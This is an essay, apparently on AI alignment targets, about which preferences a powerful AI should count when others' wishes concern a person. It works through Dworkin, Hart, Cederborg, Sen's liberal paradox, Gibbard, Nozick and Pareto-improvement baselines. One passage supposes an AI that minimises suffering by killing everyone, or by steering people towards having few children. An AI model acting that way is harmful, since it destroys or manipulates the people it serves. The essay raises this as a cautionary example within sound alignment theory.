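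Wanting to win a race, or to have the best garden in the street, is partly a wish to be ahead of other people. If an AI's builders exclude every preference that is satisfied by someone else's loss, they will exclude a lot of ordinary ambition along with cruelty. Harsanyi might accept this, since he would exclude envy as well as sadism.

### Excluding everything about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a filter in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that does exclude the believer's wish. He distinguished a personal preference, which is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference, which is about other people's. A white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that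 a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences. Otherwise, what people get depends partly on how much others like or respect them, and the calculation no longer treats them as equals.

All four preferences about Steve are external, so Dworkin's filter removes them. Steve's own wishes to be well, to be free and to be left in peace still count, so his mother's and the abolitionist's preferences are needed only when he can't speak for himself, perhaps because he is a baby, or because he grew up in slavery and has never thought of objecting to it. In those cases, if the AI learns of no wishes from Steve, the filter leaves it with none on his behalf. But the filter keeps the planter's wish for Steve's unpaid labour, because that is a wish for the planter's own enjoyment of a good.

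The filter can also exclude people's wishes about their own lives. Dworkin applied it to someone who wants less of something so that other people can have more. Chang points out that a planner who used the filter would not count the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling as a benefit, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would instead count people's moral views about their own lives and exclude only those about other people's. A vegetarian could then have the AI keep meat out of her own meals but not her neighbour's.

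Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, attacked the argument for the filter in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), which Nino (1992) reprinted in the anthology *Rights*. Dworkin had called counting external preferences a form of double counting. One of his examples was a swimming pool that swimmers want for themselves and some non-swimmers want for the swimmers' sake. Hart replied that each swimmer and each of these non-swimmers is counted only once, and that leaving out the non-swimmers would be "undercounting".

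Hart also cited a real case, England's relaxation of its law against homosexual relations in 1967. He thought the support of heterosexual liberals, who had nothing to gain, may well have tipped the balance. These liberals resemble the abolitionist. A filter that excluded their preferences would have removed allies of the people it was supposed to protect, although it would also have excluded the preferences of people who opposed the change.

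Dworkin's deeper claim was that denying people a liberty because of others' external preferences treats them as inferior. Hart disagreed with this too. A minority that loses a fair vote may learn only that it has too few supporters, and it can try to win more. A majority that overrides someone's way of life because it thinks it sinful may even be acting out of concern for him. Hart thought banning someone's worship is wrong because of the damage to that person's life, not because of how he is treated compared with others, since a tyrant who banned all worship would treat everyone alike and do more harm.

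Dworkin answered in 1985 that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument. He restated the argument with the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. A utilitarian gives everyone's preferences equal weight, and so can't be neutral towards a preference that contradicts this principle.

Hart seems right about the counting, but Dworkin's second argument is better than his first, and it also applies to a restricted AI. If Karim wants the AI to give Ruth's wishes less weight than his own, its builders can ignore that wish without judging his character, because he is objecting to the rule that protects his own wishes.

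Chang finds this second argument both too broad and too narrow. Every moral theory that competes with utilitarianism contradicts it, including egalitarian theories far more appealing than Nazism, so a utilitarian would have to ignore all of their supporters. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who simply feels more sympathy for people of his own race and wants them to do well, because he doesn't hold any theory. It also doesn't apply to the believer, who may think that Steve's wishes deserve the same weight as anyone's and still want him saved.

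Chang concludes that people building a social calculation should also exclude partial affection, because it doesn't fit the impartial standpoint from which they add up preferences. Harsanyi had reached a similar view by 1988. This closes the gap, but it means deliberately excluding the affection of Steve's mother.

Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, proposes letting suspect preferences help people but never hurt them. In one example, Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. She enjoys disco and gets nothing from opera. He likes both equally, but he also enjoys making her listen to music she dislikes. If all their enjoyment counts, disco gives each of them 60 units, while opera gives Robert 120 and Maria none, so the totals are the same. If Robert's spite is excluded, disco totals 120 and opera 60.

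In a second example, Maria also wants Robert to listen to opera. She wants this so much that an evening of opera is now worth 70 to her, compared with 60 for disco. A filter that removed every meddlesome preference would still choose disco, although both of them would rather have opera. Vallentyne's solution has two steps. The first is to find the options that would be acceptable with the suspect preferences removed. The second is to put all the preferences back, and to allow other options as well if they leave everyone at least as well off as one of the options from the first step. The best option by everyone's full preferences then wins if it is among those allowed. The result is disco in the first example and opera in the second. (Meddlesome preferences like Maria's are also the raw material of a famous theorem by the economist Amartya Sen.)

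This idea suits the restriction well. Ruth could never lose anything because of Karim's disapproval, and the AI could still please the sadist if Steve didn't mind. It also makes mistakes less harmful. If builders wrongly put the mother's love on the list of suspect preferences, the AI could still act on it whenever nobody lost anything as a result. But Vallentyne assumes such a list exists and doesn't argue for any particular one.

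### Letting people's own preferences decide

Goodin removes a preference when something else its holder wants gives a reason to ignore it, rather than excluding a fixed class of preferences. He finds several such reasons. People choose in ignorance, so their choices can misrepresent what they prefer. They have desires they wish they didn't have. Some of their desires contradict what their other desires imply, and there are some they would give up if other people did the same. As a last resort, Goodin draws reasons from the purpose of adding up preferences, such as Harsanyi's argument from goodwill.

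He also explains why he wants to filter preferences when rights could block the worst outcomes. In his view, a government insults a person by weighing other citizens' wish to humiliate them, even if a right then prevents the humiliation.

Steve's mother presumably approves of her own love for him, and the abolitionist of his hatred of slavery, so both preferences stay. To deal with the sadist, Goodin argues that kicking a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's dignity. The sadist therefore has an implicit preference for public policy to uphold human dignity, and an AI could act on that preference instead. This argument is ingenious but unconvincing, because the sadist only needs people in general to have dignity, and he can want that while also wanting an exception made for Steve.

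Mutual forbearance is more promising, especially for the believer. He might agree not to have the AI interfere in Steve's life as long as nobody has it interfere in his. The AI would then ignore his preference because, on balance, he wants it to. A believer who knows his church is unpopular has a good reason to accept. One who thinks eternity is at stake may refuse, and the abolitionist would certainly refuse if the planter offered to leave the abolitionist's household alone in exchange for being left alone himself.

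The deal is least reliable for the minorities who most need it. Goodin concedes that a majority may never need anything from some permanent minorities, in which case it would accept rules protecting them only because of its moral principles. He also thinks that people hold back many of their selfish preferences when they make decisions together, but he admits that they would not hold back malevolence based on principle, so policy-makers would have to filter it out.

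### Cederborg's rule

Harsanyi's filter keeps the preferences of both the believer and an abolitionist who acts out of sympathy, while Dworkin's removes them. Both men want something for Steve that they think is good for him. The difference is that Steve wants to be free and doesn't want to be converted.

Thomas Cederborg has proposed a rule for AI that brings in Steve's own view. It modifies a version of CEV in which a delegate for each person negotiates over what the AI will do, an arrangement that Cederborg thinks gives too much power to hostile delegates. If a preference is about Steve, the AI takes it into account only if

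- the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

Cederborg offers this as one way to meet a more general requirement that each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. Cederborg considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for an AI to be safe for individuals.

The sadist fails both tests, unless Steve enjoys what the sadist has in mind. The mother passes because she is concerned for Steve. So does the abolitionist, even if Steve has never thought of objecting to slavery, which fixes a gap in Dworkin's filter. The AI ignores the planter's wish to keep Steve as a slave, because the wish is about Steve but shows no concern for him and lacks his approval. This is another improvement on Dworkin's filter, which let the wish through.

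The believer is a harder case. Steve doesn't approve, but a preference has to pass only one of the two tests. The believer's therefore counts if it expresses concern, and the believer would say that no concern could be greater.

The rule therefore depends on who decides what counts as concern. If the person with the preference decides, an inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls passes the test. If Steve decides, he can exclude the believer's preference by denying that conversion would do him any good. But then the AI would also have to ignore the mother's preference while Steve is a baby, and the abolitionist's if Steve has come to accept being a slave.

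That leaves the AI or its builders, who would need a theory of well-being. This could go very badly, as an example that Cederborg uses for another purpose suggests. An AI that succeeds in minimising suffering cares what happens to people, but it kills them all because dead people don't suffer. A gentler version guides people towards long, contented lives in which hardly anyone wants more than one child. If the builders defined well-being as the absence of suffering, they would be using that AI's goal as their test of concern.

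Even with a good theory of well-being, the AI would have to identify people's motives. Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who say all the same things. Todd is against suffering. Jeff believes he is too, but he really wants other people to have the right morals, and once he learns that they never will, he wants them punished. Cederborg thinks nobody could tell them apart in a political conversation. It is fair to treat everyone in a debate as a Todd, but the designers of an AI can't assume that everyone is one. Similarly, one believer may grieve for Steve while another is offended by him, and both may say they are praying for his soul.

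The words "would approve" may help somewhat, because they let the AI consider what Steve would say if he knew more. If there is a hell, a better-informed Steve will want to be saved from it. If there isn't, a better-informed believer will stop worrying. But this settles only disagreements about facts. It doesn't help if the believer thinks a life without faith is a poor one whether or not anything comes after it.

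A natural fix is to count other people's concern for Steve without his approval only when he can't form a view of his own. This would give his mother a say while he was a baby but give the believer none once he was an adult. Someone would still have to decide whether a man who grew up in slavery and accepts it has formed a view of his own.

It is also unclear when a preference is "about" Steve. A commenter suggested to Cederborg that people could ask an AI to erase all memory of them from anyone who hates them. Cederborg replied that this wouldn't stop fanatics who want every heretic punished, because they don't need to know who the heretics are. So a preference can be about Steve even if the person who holds it has never heard of him.

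On a reading that broad, the abolitionist's preference is also about the planter, who would have to give Steve up. The abolitionist needn't care about the planter's well-being, and the planter doesn't approve of the preference. If the rule protects everyone whom a preference is about, the planter can have the abolitionist's preference ignored, along with Steve's own wish to get away from him. Builders can prevent this only by deciding that Steve's freedom is Steve's business and not the planter's. Mill treated that kind of question as already settled when he made his comparison with the purse.

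## Why control over one's own affairs can lead to contradiction

Suppose people did settle what belongs to whom, so that everyone agreed that Ruth's prayers were Ruth's business and Karim's evenings were Karim's. There would then be an obvious rule for a restricted AI. It lets each person decide the matters that are theirs alone, and on everything else it follows the preferences that everyone shares. Neither half of this rule looks as if it could override anybody. But Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no AI can always follow both halves. (The title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists name the principle of following unanimous preferences.)

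### One copy of a scandalous book

Sen's example has two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he fears what Lewd might do afterwards. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, and he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

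| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

An AI that followed the rule would reason as follows:

1. "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Prude reads, so Prude decides between them. He prefers nobody to read it, so the AI can't choose "Prude reads it".
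2. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads, so Lewd decides. He prefers to read it, so the AI can't choose "nobody reads it".
3. "Prude reads it" and "Lewd reads it" differ for both of them, so neither decides alone. Both prefer Prude to read it, so the AI can't choose "Lewd reads it".

No outcome is left for the AI to choose. Doing nothing doesn't solve the problem, because leaving the book on the shelf is one of the three outcomes, and Lewd has the right to reject it.

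The theorem covers any rule for choosing from a set of available outcomes. No rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an answer however people rank the outcomes.
- **The weak Pareto principle.** If everyone ranks *x* above *y*, the rule never chooses *y* when *x* is available.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. Being decisive over a pair means that the rule never chooses the one you rank lower when the other is available.

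Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of lecture slides named after Sen's paper, divides the proof into three cases. If both people are decisive over the same pair, they contradict each other as soon as they disagree about it. If their pairs have one outcome in common, rankings like Prude's and Lewd's produce the cycle above. If their pairs don't overlap, let the first person be decisive over *x* and *y* and the second over *z* and *w*, and suppose they rank the outcomes like this:

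- first person: *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*
- second person: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

The first person's control excludes *y*, and the second person's excludes *w*. Both people rank *y* above *z* and *w* above *x*, which excludes *z* and *x*, so again no option is left.

Minimal liberalism is a very weak demand, since it gives only two people control over one pair of outcomes each, whereas a liberal would want everyone to control thousands. The AI could meet it, along with the other conditions, if it only had to choose between two outcomes at a time. It would pick Prude over Lewd as the reader, Lewd over nobody, and nobody over Prude. The conditions conflict when all three outcomes are available at once.

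*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that the two decisions in Sen's example aren't independent, because only one person can have the book. But the contradiction remains even if there is a second copy and both men can read it. Suppose Prude ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst, as nobody reads it, only Prude does, only Lewd does, both do. Lewd's ranking is both, only Prude, only Lewd, nobody. Whatever the other does, Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads it, though both would prefer that only Prude did.

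In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard used rankings with this structure for two people, each choosing the colour of their own bedroom walls. The rankings form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person prefers one option whatever the other does, but if both choose that way, both end up worse off than if they had both done the opposite.

### Two people getting dressed

In another of Gibbard's examples, also about bedroom walls, personal control leads to a contradiction even without appealing to unanimity. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura retold it with shirts in a 1992 paper, which Suzumura (2007) reprinted in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. A conformist and a non-conformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants their shirts to match, and the non-conformist wants them to differ.

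| Conformist wears | Non-conformist wears | Conformist's ranking | Non-conformist's ranking | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | 1st | 3rd | the non-conformist, who would rather wear blue |
| white | blue | 4th | 2nd | the conformist, who would rather wear blue |
| blue | blue | 2nd | 4th | the non-conformist, who would rather wear white |
| blue | white | 3rd | 1st | the conformist, who would rather wear white |

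In each row, one man would prefer the outcome in which only he changes his shirt. If each man has the final say between outcomes that differ only in his own shirt, the AI has to reject all four outcomes.

Each man controls two pairs of outcomes, one for each shirt the other might be wearing. Sen's condition only requires that each man control one pair, which wouldn't be enough to exclude all four outcomes. But it would be odd to let the conformist choose his shirt when the other man wears white but not when the other man wears blue. The contradiction is also hard to blame on prudery, because neither man disapproves of anything the other does. Each cares about the other's shirt only because of how his own will look beside it.

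### Waiving a right

Gibbard considered protecting only unconditional preferences. The conformist wants to match the other man's shirt and the non-conformist wants to differ, so neither has an unconditional preference between his own shirts. An AI that followed this rule would avoid the contradiction over shirts, but it would give neither man a protected say over what he wears. It would still face a contradiction in the case with two copies of the book, because Prude's wish not to read it and Lewd's wish to read it are both unconditional.

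Gibbard's solution was to make rights waivable, on the principle that a person may use them or bargain them away. Suppose somebody has the right to insist on *x* instead of *y*. After he insists on *x*, other people might use their own rights, or everyone might move to an outcome they all prefer. Under his rule, the person waives the right if this could leave him with some outcome other than *y* that he likes no better than *y*.

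With one copy of the book, Prude can insist that nobody reads it instead of reading it himself. But Lewd can then insist on reading it, which is the outcome Prude likes least, so Prude waives his right. Lewd keeps his because he uses it to avoid his own worst outcome, so he can't end up worse off by using it. The AI gives the book to Prude. This satisfies the preference they share, and Prude is better off than if both had insisted on their rights.

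However, the AI has waived Prude's right without his agreement, because it calculated that doing so would suit him. Suzumura finds the result hard to accept in the bedroom walls example, where each person ends up with the colour he dislikes whatever colour the other has. The same happens with two copies of the book, since Prude reads his copy and Lewd doesn't read his.

It would be better for the AI to ask. If Prude promises to read the book in exchange for Lewd's promise not to, the AI can respect a real contract, although somebody may have to check that Prude reads it. Bargaining isn't a general solution, though. Breyer and Gardner (1980), in *Liberal paradox, game equilibrium, and Gibbard optimum*, modelled liberal rights as a game and found that voluntary cooperation doesn't by itself remove the paradox. There may be no stable agreement, because some group could do better by breaking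 away from any agreement people reach.

Gibbard's rule removes the contradiction in the shirt example but still leaves the AI two possible outcomes. If the conformist is in blue and the non-conformist is in white, the conformist waives his right to change into white, because the non-conformist might then change into blue. If both are in white, the non-conformist waives his right to change into blue, because the conformist might follow him. Each man keeps the right that gets him out of his worst outcome, so the AI can put both men in white, or the conformist in blue and the non-conformist in white.

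Whether waiving rights avoids the contradiction depends on when people waive them. The economist Jerry Kelly objected that people have no reason to waive a right when the worst that can happen is that they end up no better off. He proposed that they waive it only if they could end up worse off, but Suzumura proved that this rule brings the contradiction back. Suppose the conformist dislikes both mismatches equally and the non-conformist dislikes both matches equally. Then using a right can never leave either man worse off than he was, so neither waives any rights, and the AI again has to reject all four outcomes.

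Suzumura also asked whether it would help if people could fully predict each other's strategies, which is relevant to an AI that can predict people well. In the prisoner's dilemma, foresight can support the outcome both prefer, in which each gives up his own favourite. In the version of the shirt example with equal dislikes, no outcome is stable for both men, because one always wants to match and the other to differ.

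An AI that follows Gibbard's rule is still trying to satisfy preferences. It treats a right as a way for the person who holds it to get what they want, and sets the right aside when it expects that using it would lead to an outcome that person likes less.

### Minding one's own business

Prude cares more about what Lewd reads than about what he reads himself. In 1975 the mathematician Julian Blau called this kind of preference meddlesome, and found a way to identify it from a person's ranking alone, without measuring feelings on a numerical scale. One preference is stronger than another if it spans all of the other's part of the ranking and more. By this test, both men are meddlesome. Prude's wish not to read the book runs from his first place to his second, but his wish that Lewd not read it runs from first to third. Lewd's wish to read the book runs from second to third, but his wish that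 Prude read it runs from first to third.

When two people control one pair each, and the pairs are different, the contradiction arises only if both are meddlers, meaning that each disagrees with the other about the other's pair and cares more about it than about his own. In the case with *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, the first person controls the choice between *x* and *y*, which are in the middle of his ranking, but he disagrees with the second person about *w* and *z*, which are at the ends. The same is true of the second person with the pairs swapped. If either of them cared more about his own pair, there would be no cycle, and an AI could follow both halves of its rule.

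The AI would still need a policy for two meddlers. If it suspends their rights and keeps the principle of unanimity, it can't give the book to Lewd, but the principle doesn't settle whether to give it to Prude or leave it on the shelf. If it keeps their rights and ignores their shared preference, it gives the book to Lewd.

Sen preferred to limit unanimity, and in 1976 he proposed doing so through people's own wishes about which of their preferences should count. In Suzumura's version, a liberal is someone who asks for his preferences to count only where they are compatible with what others want in their own protected spheres. If Prude is a liberal in this sense, he still wishes that Lewd wouldn't read the book, but he doesn't want the AI to act on that wish. Prude and Lewd then no longer make a unanimous demand for Prude to read it, and Lewd gets the book. One liberal is enough, since the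 result is the same if Lewd is the liberal instead.

This solution is attractive because the AI still satisfies people's preferences, including their preferences about how it should use their preferences. But it works only if at least one of the two men is a liberal. Otherwise, the AI can only ignore their shared preference against their will, and it needs one of the moral grounds for filtering preferences about other people. Those grounds may not apply, because Prude's objection might come from a real concern about how Lewd will behave after reading the book, as Geist points out.

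None of this resolves the shirt example. Ignoring shared preferences doesn't help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on them. Blau's test gives inconsistent results about who is meddling, since the conformist cares more about the other man's staying in white than about his own shirt when both are in white, but more about his own shirt when both are in blue. An AI that suspended both men's rights would reach the same two outcomes as Gibbard's rule, because both men prefer matching in white to matching in blue, and both prefer the mismatch with the conformist in blue to the one with him in white.

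Blau's test compares how strongly one person feels about different things. Suzumura also considered a rule that compares different people's situations. Under this rule, nobody can insist on *x* over *y* if the worst-off person would do at least as well under *y*. He proved that limiting rights in this way makes them compatible with unanimity. In one of his examples, one of two meddlers is disabled and worse off than the other in every possible outcome, so the rule picks the outcome he likes best. An AI following this rule is satisfying preferences again, but with priority for the worst off, and it has to be able to identify them.

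Another way to avoid the contradiction is to narrow what counts as a person's own affairs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a form of personal control is compatible with a form of unanimity, but it counts a choice as a person's own only if everyone else is indifferent to it. This definition protects only choices that nobody else would interfere with anyway, so neither man has a protected choice about the book or about his shirt.

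### Rights that come before rankings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to treat rights as instructions about how society should rank outcomes. In Nozick's view, people use their rights to fix certain features of the world, and any social ranking applies only to the options that remain.

In the book example, Prude declines to read, which removes "Prude reads it". Lewd decides to read, which removes "nobody reads it". Only "Lewd reads it" remains, so the AI hands him the book without having to rank any options. The two men's shared preference for "Prude reads it" makes no difference, because Prude's refusal has already removed that option. In the shirt example, each man chooses his own shirt, and the two choices together determine the outcome.

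Suzumura traces a line of work from Nozick's remarks to his own 1992 paper with Gaertner and Pattanaik, which describes rights as game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. On this account, the right to choose a shirt is the freedom to put on either of your shirts without anyone stopping you. It doesn't guarantee that you will like the result of everyone's choices combined.

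The paper's main argument for this view uses the same two men. Suppose each must dress without knowing what the other likes or will wear, and each picks the shirt whose worst result is less bad. For the conformist, the worst result is his third choice if he wears blue and his fourth if he wears white, so he wears blue. The non-conformist wears white for similar reasons. The conformist would now rather be in white, so by Sen's definition the outcome may violate his right. But nobody interfered with him; he guessed wrong.

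Sen's definition can also give people too much power. If the conformist were decisive over both of his pairs, the AI would have to exclude both mismatches, which would guarantee that he matched. Being free to choose his own shirt does not give him that power. Similarly, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura take a right to be different to mean that nobody may punish you for standing out, not that other people must dress in a way that makes you stand out.

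They also mention Sen's point that a man who always chooses vegetarian food seems to lose something if somebody gives him vegetarian food without letting him choose, even though he eats the same meal. This matters a great deal for a powerful AI. If it could predict everyone's decisions, it might lay out the shirt each person would have chosen that morning and never frustrate a preference. Under a game form, it would have to let people choose their own shirts.

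This seems to be the best answer to the shirt example, because two people can now make independent choices without contradiction. It doesn't reconcile rights with unanimity in the book example. An AI with two copies would offer one to each man. Lewd would take his and Prude would refuse, although both would prefer the reverse. The AI would let them swap roles by agreement if the game form allowed contracts, but it wouldn't impose the swap. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura don't try to solve this conflict, and they believe it persists under virtually any plausible idea of rights. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, describes a later theorem by the philosopher Hun Chung that extends the conflict to people who understand the options differently. The AI therefore wouldn't resolve the conflict just by recognizing that Prude considers the book filth and Lewd considers it literature.

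An AI that follows Nozick or uses game forms enforces rights. It satisfies preferences only to the extent that people satisfy their own by acting within those rights. Its builders also have to decide which actions the game form permits, such as whether Lewd may take the only copy, and this again raises the question of who owns what.

### From books to chatbots

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to give the answers that raters prefer. Mishra concludes that no model trained this way by democratic methods can respect every user's private preferences, and recommends building models for narrower groups.

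Mishra's example doesn't produce a contradiction. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. From best to worst, the first rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets "complicated" defeat "fascist" and lets the second rater's preference for "not fascist" over "complicated" prevail. But the raters disagree about "fascist" and "not fascist", so unanimity doesn't exclude "not fascist", and the model can choose it. Mishra's general conclusion is also too strong, because Sen proved only that every rule fails for some possible set of rankings. A rule may still work for an actual group of users.

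The chapter *Aggregation*, from a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, presents the book example as a warning about "nosy" preferences, which it describes as ubiquitous in content moderation. One example is not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. That preference is about what others read, but few liberals would consider bomb-making the reader's own affair, so there may be no personal right for unanimity to conflict with. The chapter also links the paradox to disputes between users who want free expression and users who want a safe environment. Most such disputes are ordinary disagreements, and they become cases of Sen's paradox only if everyone would prefer some other outcome to the one people's personal choices produce.

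This could still happen by design. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes judging AI systems by conditions from voting theory, including a version of Pareto efficiency. Under this condition, the system shouldn't select an output if everyone likes some alternative at least as much and someone likes it more. An AI that always met this condition couldn't also guarantee Prude and Lewd control over their own reading.

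Giving each user a separate model, as Mishra's recommendation might suggest, would help people who care only about their own conversations. It would do less for Prude and Lewd, who also care about each other's. Prude's model would leave the novel out and Lewd's would quote it freely, but both men would still prefer that Prude's model quote it and Lewd's leave it out.

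## Acting only when nobody objects

Prude and Lewd agree about very little, but they do agree that Prude should have the book rather than Lewd. Larger groups rarely manage even that. Suppose an AI proposes something to *n* people, and each of them objects with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody objects is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person has a one in ten chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that nobody will object is 73 per cent with three people, 35 per cent with ten, and about 0.5 per cent with fifty.

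A very powerful AI would affect about eight billion people. Even if it is so careful that each person has only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting, it should expect about 8,000 objections. The chance of getting none is about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. For an even chance of getting none, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

These figures are for the no-objection version. Under the unanimity version, anyone who doesn't care also blocks the proposal, so in the case of Ruth's green door, *p* is close to 1 for everyone except Ruth.

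In reality objections aren't independent, because people share needs, religions and sources of news. If everyone always reacted alike, the chance of no objection would be 1 − *p*, however many people there were. Shared interests can therefore let a proposal pass, but only if very few people decide independently. Suppose one person in a thousand does so, with the same one-in-a-million chance of objecting, and everyone else belongs to a community that is happy with the plan. That leaves eight million independent people, and the chance that none objects is about one in 3,000. If only one person in ten thousand decides independently, the chance rises to 45 per cent. Shared interests can also make agreement impossible, as when half the world would gain from diverting a river and the other half would lose.

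The AI could look for better proposals. If people judged each plan independently, some plan would probably please everyone, because the number of plans that two pages of text can describe is far larger than one divided by that tiny probability. But somebody who dislikes one plan usually dislikes similar ones, and somebody who doesn't want the AI to act at all will object to every plan.

### Worse off than what?

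An AI can't ask eight billion people about every decision, so it would probably check for itself whether a plan makes anyone worse off. To do that, it needs a baseline, which is the situation it compares the plan with.

Suppose Ruth, Karim and Lotte share a well. The AI offers to repair it and deliver 50 litres of water a day to Ruth, 30 to Karim and 40 to Lotte. The city was going to lay a water pipe to Lotte's side of the courtyard, but dropped the plan when the AI arrived. Ruth then ordered a deeper pipe for herself, which will soon take most of the well's water unless the AI steps in.

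| Baseline | Ruth | Karim | Lotte | Who is worse off under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present state | 40 | 25 | 20 | nobody |
| Inaction by the AI | 60 | 10 | 10 | Ruth |
| A world without the AI | 40 | 25 | 50 | Lotte |
| An equal share of the 120 litres | 40 | 40 | 40 | Karim |

The plan passes under one baseline, and under each of the others a different person can block it.

None of the four baselines is obviously right. The present state is the easiest to measure, but it won't last, so a plan could leave everyone slightly better off than today but much worse off than they would have been next year without the plan. Using inaction as the baseline rewards Ruth for ordering her pipe and gives people who know the rule in advance a reason to order more pipes. A world without the AI becomes harder to reconstruct the longer the AI has been around. An equal share ignores what people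 already own, and Ruth may object that the well is in her garden.

Two similar baselines are easy to confuse. *A list of core AI safety problems*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher davidad, describes the status quo as a course of events in which "no powerful AI systems take any actions". In a later comment, davidad used a world with no superintelligence as the baseline for Pareto improvements. These baselines are the same for most purposes, but they differ for Lotte, who lost her pipe because the AI arrived, and for anyone who minds that the AI exists.

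### The argument that nothing passes

People who mind that the AI exists are central to an argument of Cederborg's. One proposed repair to CEV would let people's delegates negotiate only over Pareto improvements, so that no fanatic could ask the AI to torture anybody. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg replies that for a large population there are no Pareto improvements to negotiate over, because whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, makes someone worse off. In discussions with commenters, Cederborg gave the reasoning in more detail:

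1. The AI may do only what leaves nobody worse off than in a world without it, and each person's own preferences settle what counts as worse.
2. Among billions of people there is at least one like Bob. Bob thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the fate of the world. Nothing the AI could offer him would change his mind.
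3. At least one person whom Bob considers a heretic, called Dave, would rather have no AI than have one punish him.
4. Whatever the AI does, it either punishes Dave or doesn't. If it does nothing, it doesn't punish him.

So every course of action leaves either Bob or Dave worse off, and the set of Pareto improvements is empty.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is the most open to doubt. A commenter tested it with an example involving nine heretics, one fanatic and a machine that can make 20 cakes. The fanatic gains one unit of satisfaction from each cake he gets and loses one from each cake a heretic gets. If the AI gives him 11 cakes and each heretic one, every heretic gains one unit and he gains 11 − 9 = 2. Hatred alone therefore doesn't rule out a Pareto improvement. Bob differs from the fanatic because nothing would compensate him for what he objects to.

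It is hard to say how many people are like that. The commenter cited a survey in which more than 16 per cent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. People can agree with that statement without giving anything up, so the figure is weak evidence of who would turn down a lifetime of cake. But the argument holds if there is even one Bob. If one person in a billion is like him, independently of everyone else, the chance of finding at least one among eight billion is 99.97 per cent. Extrapolation might persuade many Bobs that there are no heretics, but it would have to persuade all of them.

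The commenter first estimated a 20 per cent chance that people like Bob would rule out every Pareto improvement. The commenter hoped the AI could build a successor that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to. Cederborg answered that Bob would see building such a successor as another way of neglecting the duty. The commenter eventually accepted the argument completely for this baseline, and suggested instead comparing plans with what would happen if the AI existed and did nothing, so that Bob couldn't complain that it exists.

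Cederborg replied with a second character, Bob2, who doesn't regard a machine as a person if it never acts, and so doesn't blame it for failing to punish. But if it acts without punishing Dave, even just to bake a cake, Bob2 considers it an unethical ruler. He therefore blocks every action that leaves Dave alone. The conclusion is a little weaker here, because an AI that does nothing is useless but can't make anyone worse off.

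Ignoring hostile preferences would not always prevent a deadlock, as Cederborg shows with an example that involves no hostility. Intef and Ahmose follow different periods of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once took apart an older temple and used its stones for a newer one, which is now also in ruins. Intef thinks that anyone who can use the stones to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty. Neither wants to hurt anyone, and almost nobody else cares about the stones, but the same stones can't rebuild both temples, so at least one of the two men will object to anything the AI does.

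The argument seems right if every preference counts and every veto is absolute. That test is much stricter than what people usually mean by a Pareto improvement. Cederborg points out that an economist who calls a new policy a Pareto improvement hasn't checked with people who want heretics to burn. The economist assumes that such people don't matter, and an AI's builders would have to state that assumption and defend it.

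The argument also doesn't quite refute davidad, whose list asks for plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A plan can be close even if no plan fully meets that standard, but then the AI needs a way to measure closeness. It would also be minimizing conflict rather than acting only when nobody objects.

### The economists' case for a veto

Economists defended vetoes long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the tax to pay for it, and pass it only with nearly unanimous support. He reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, there must be a way to divide the cost that leaves everyone better off, so if nobody can find one, the project probably isn't worth it.

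The American economists Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), turned this into a theory of how to choose a voting rule. Suppose a decision needs the agreement of *k* people out of *n*. Let *E*(*k*) be the harm a person expects to suffer from decisions that others make against their will, and *D*(*k*) the expected cost of reaching agreement. A sensible person chooses the *k* that minimises

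*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

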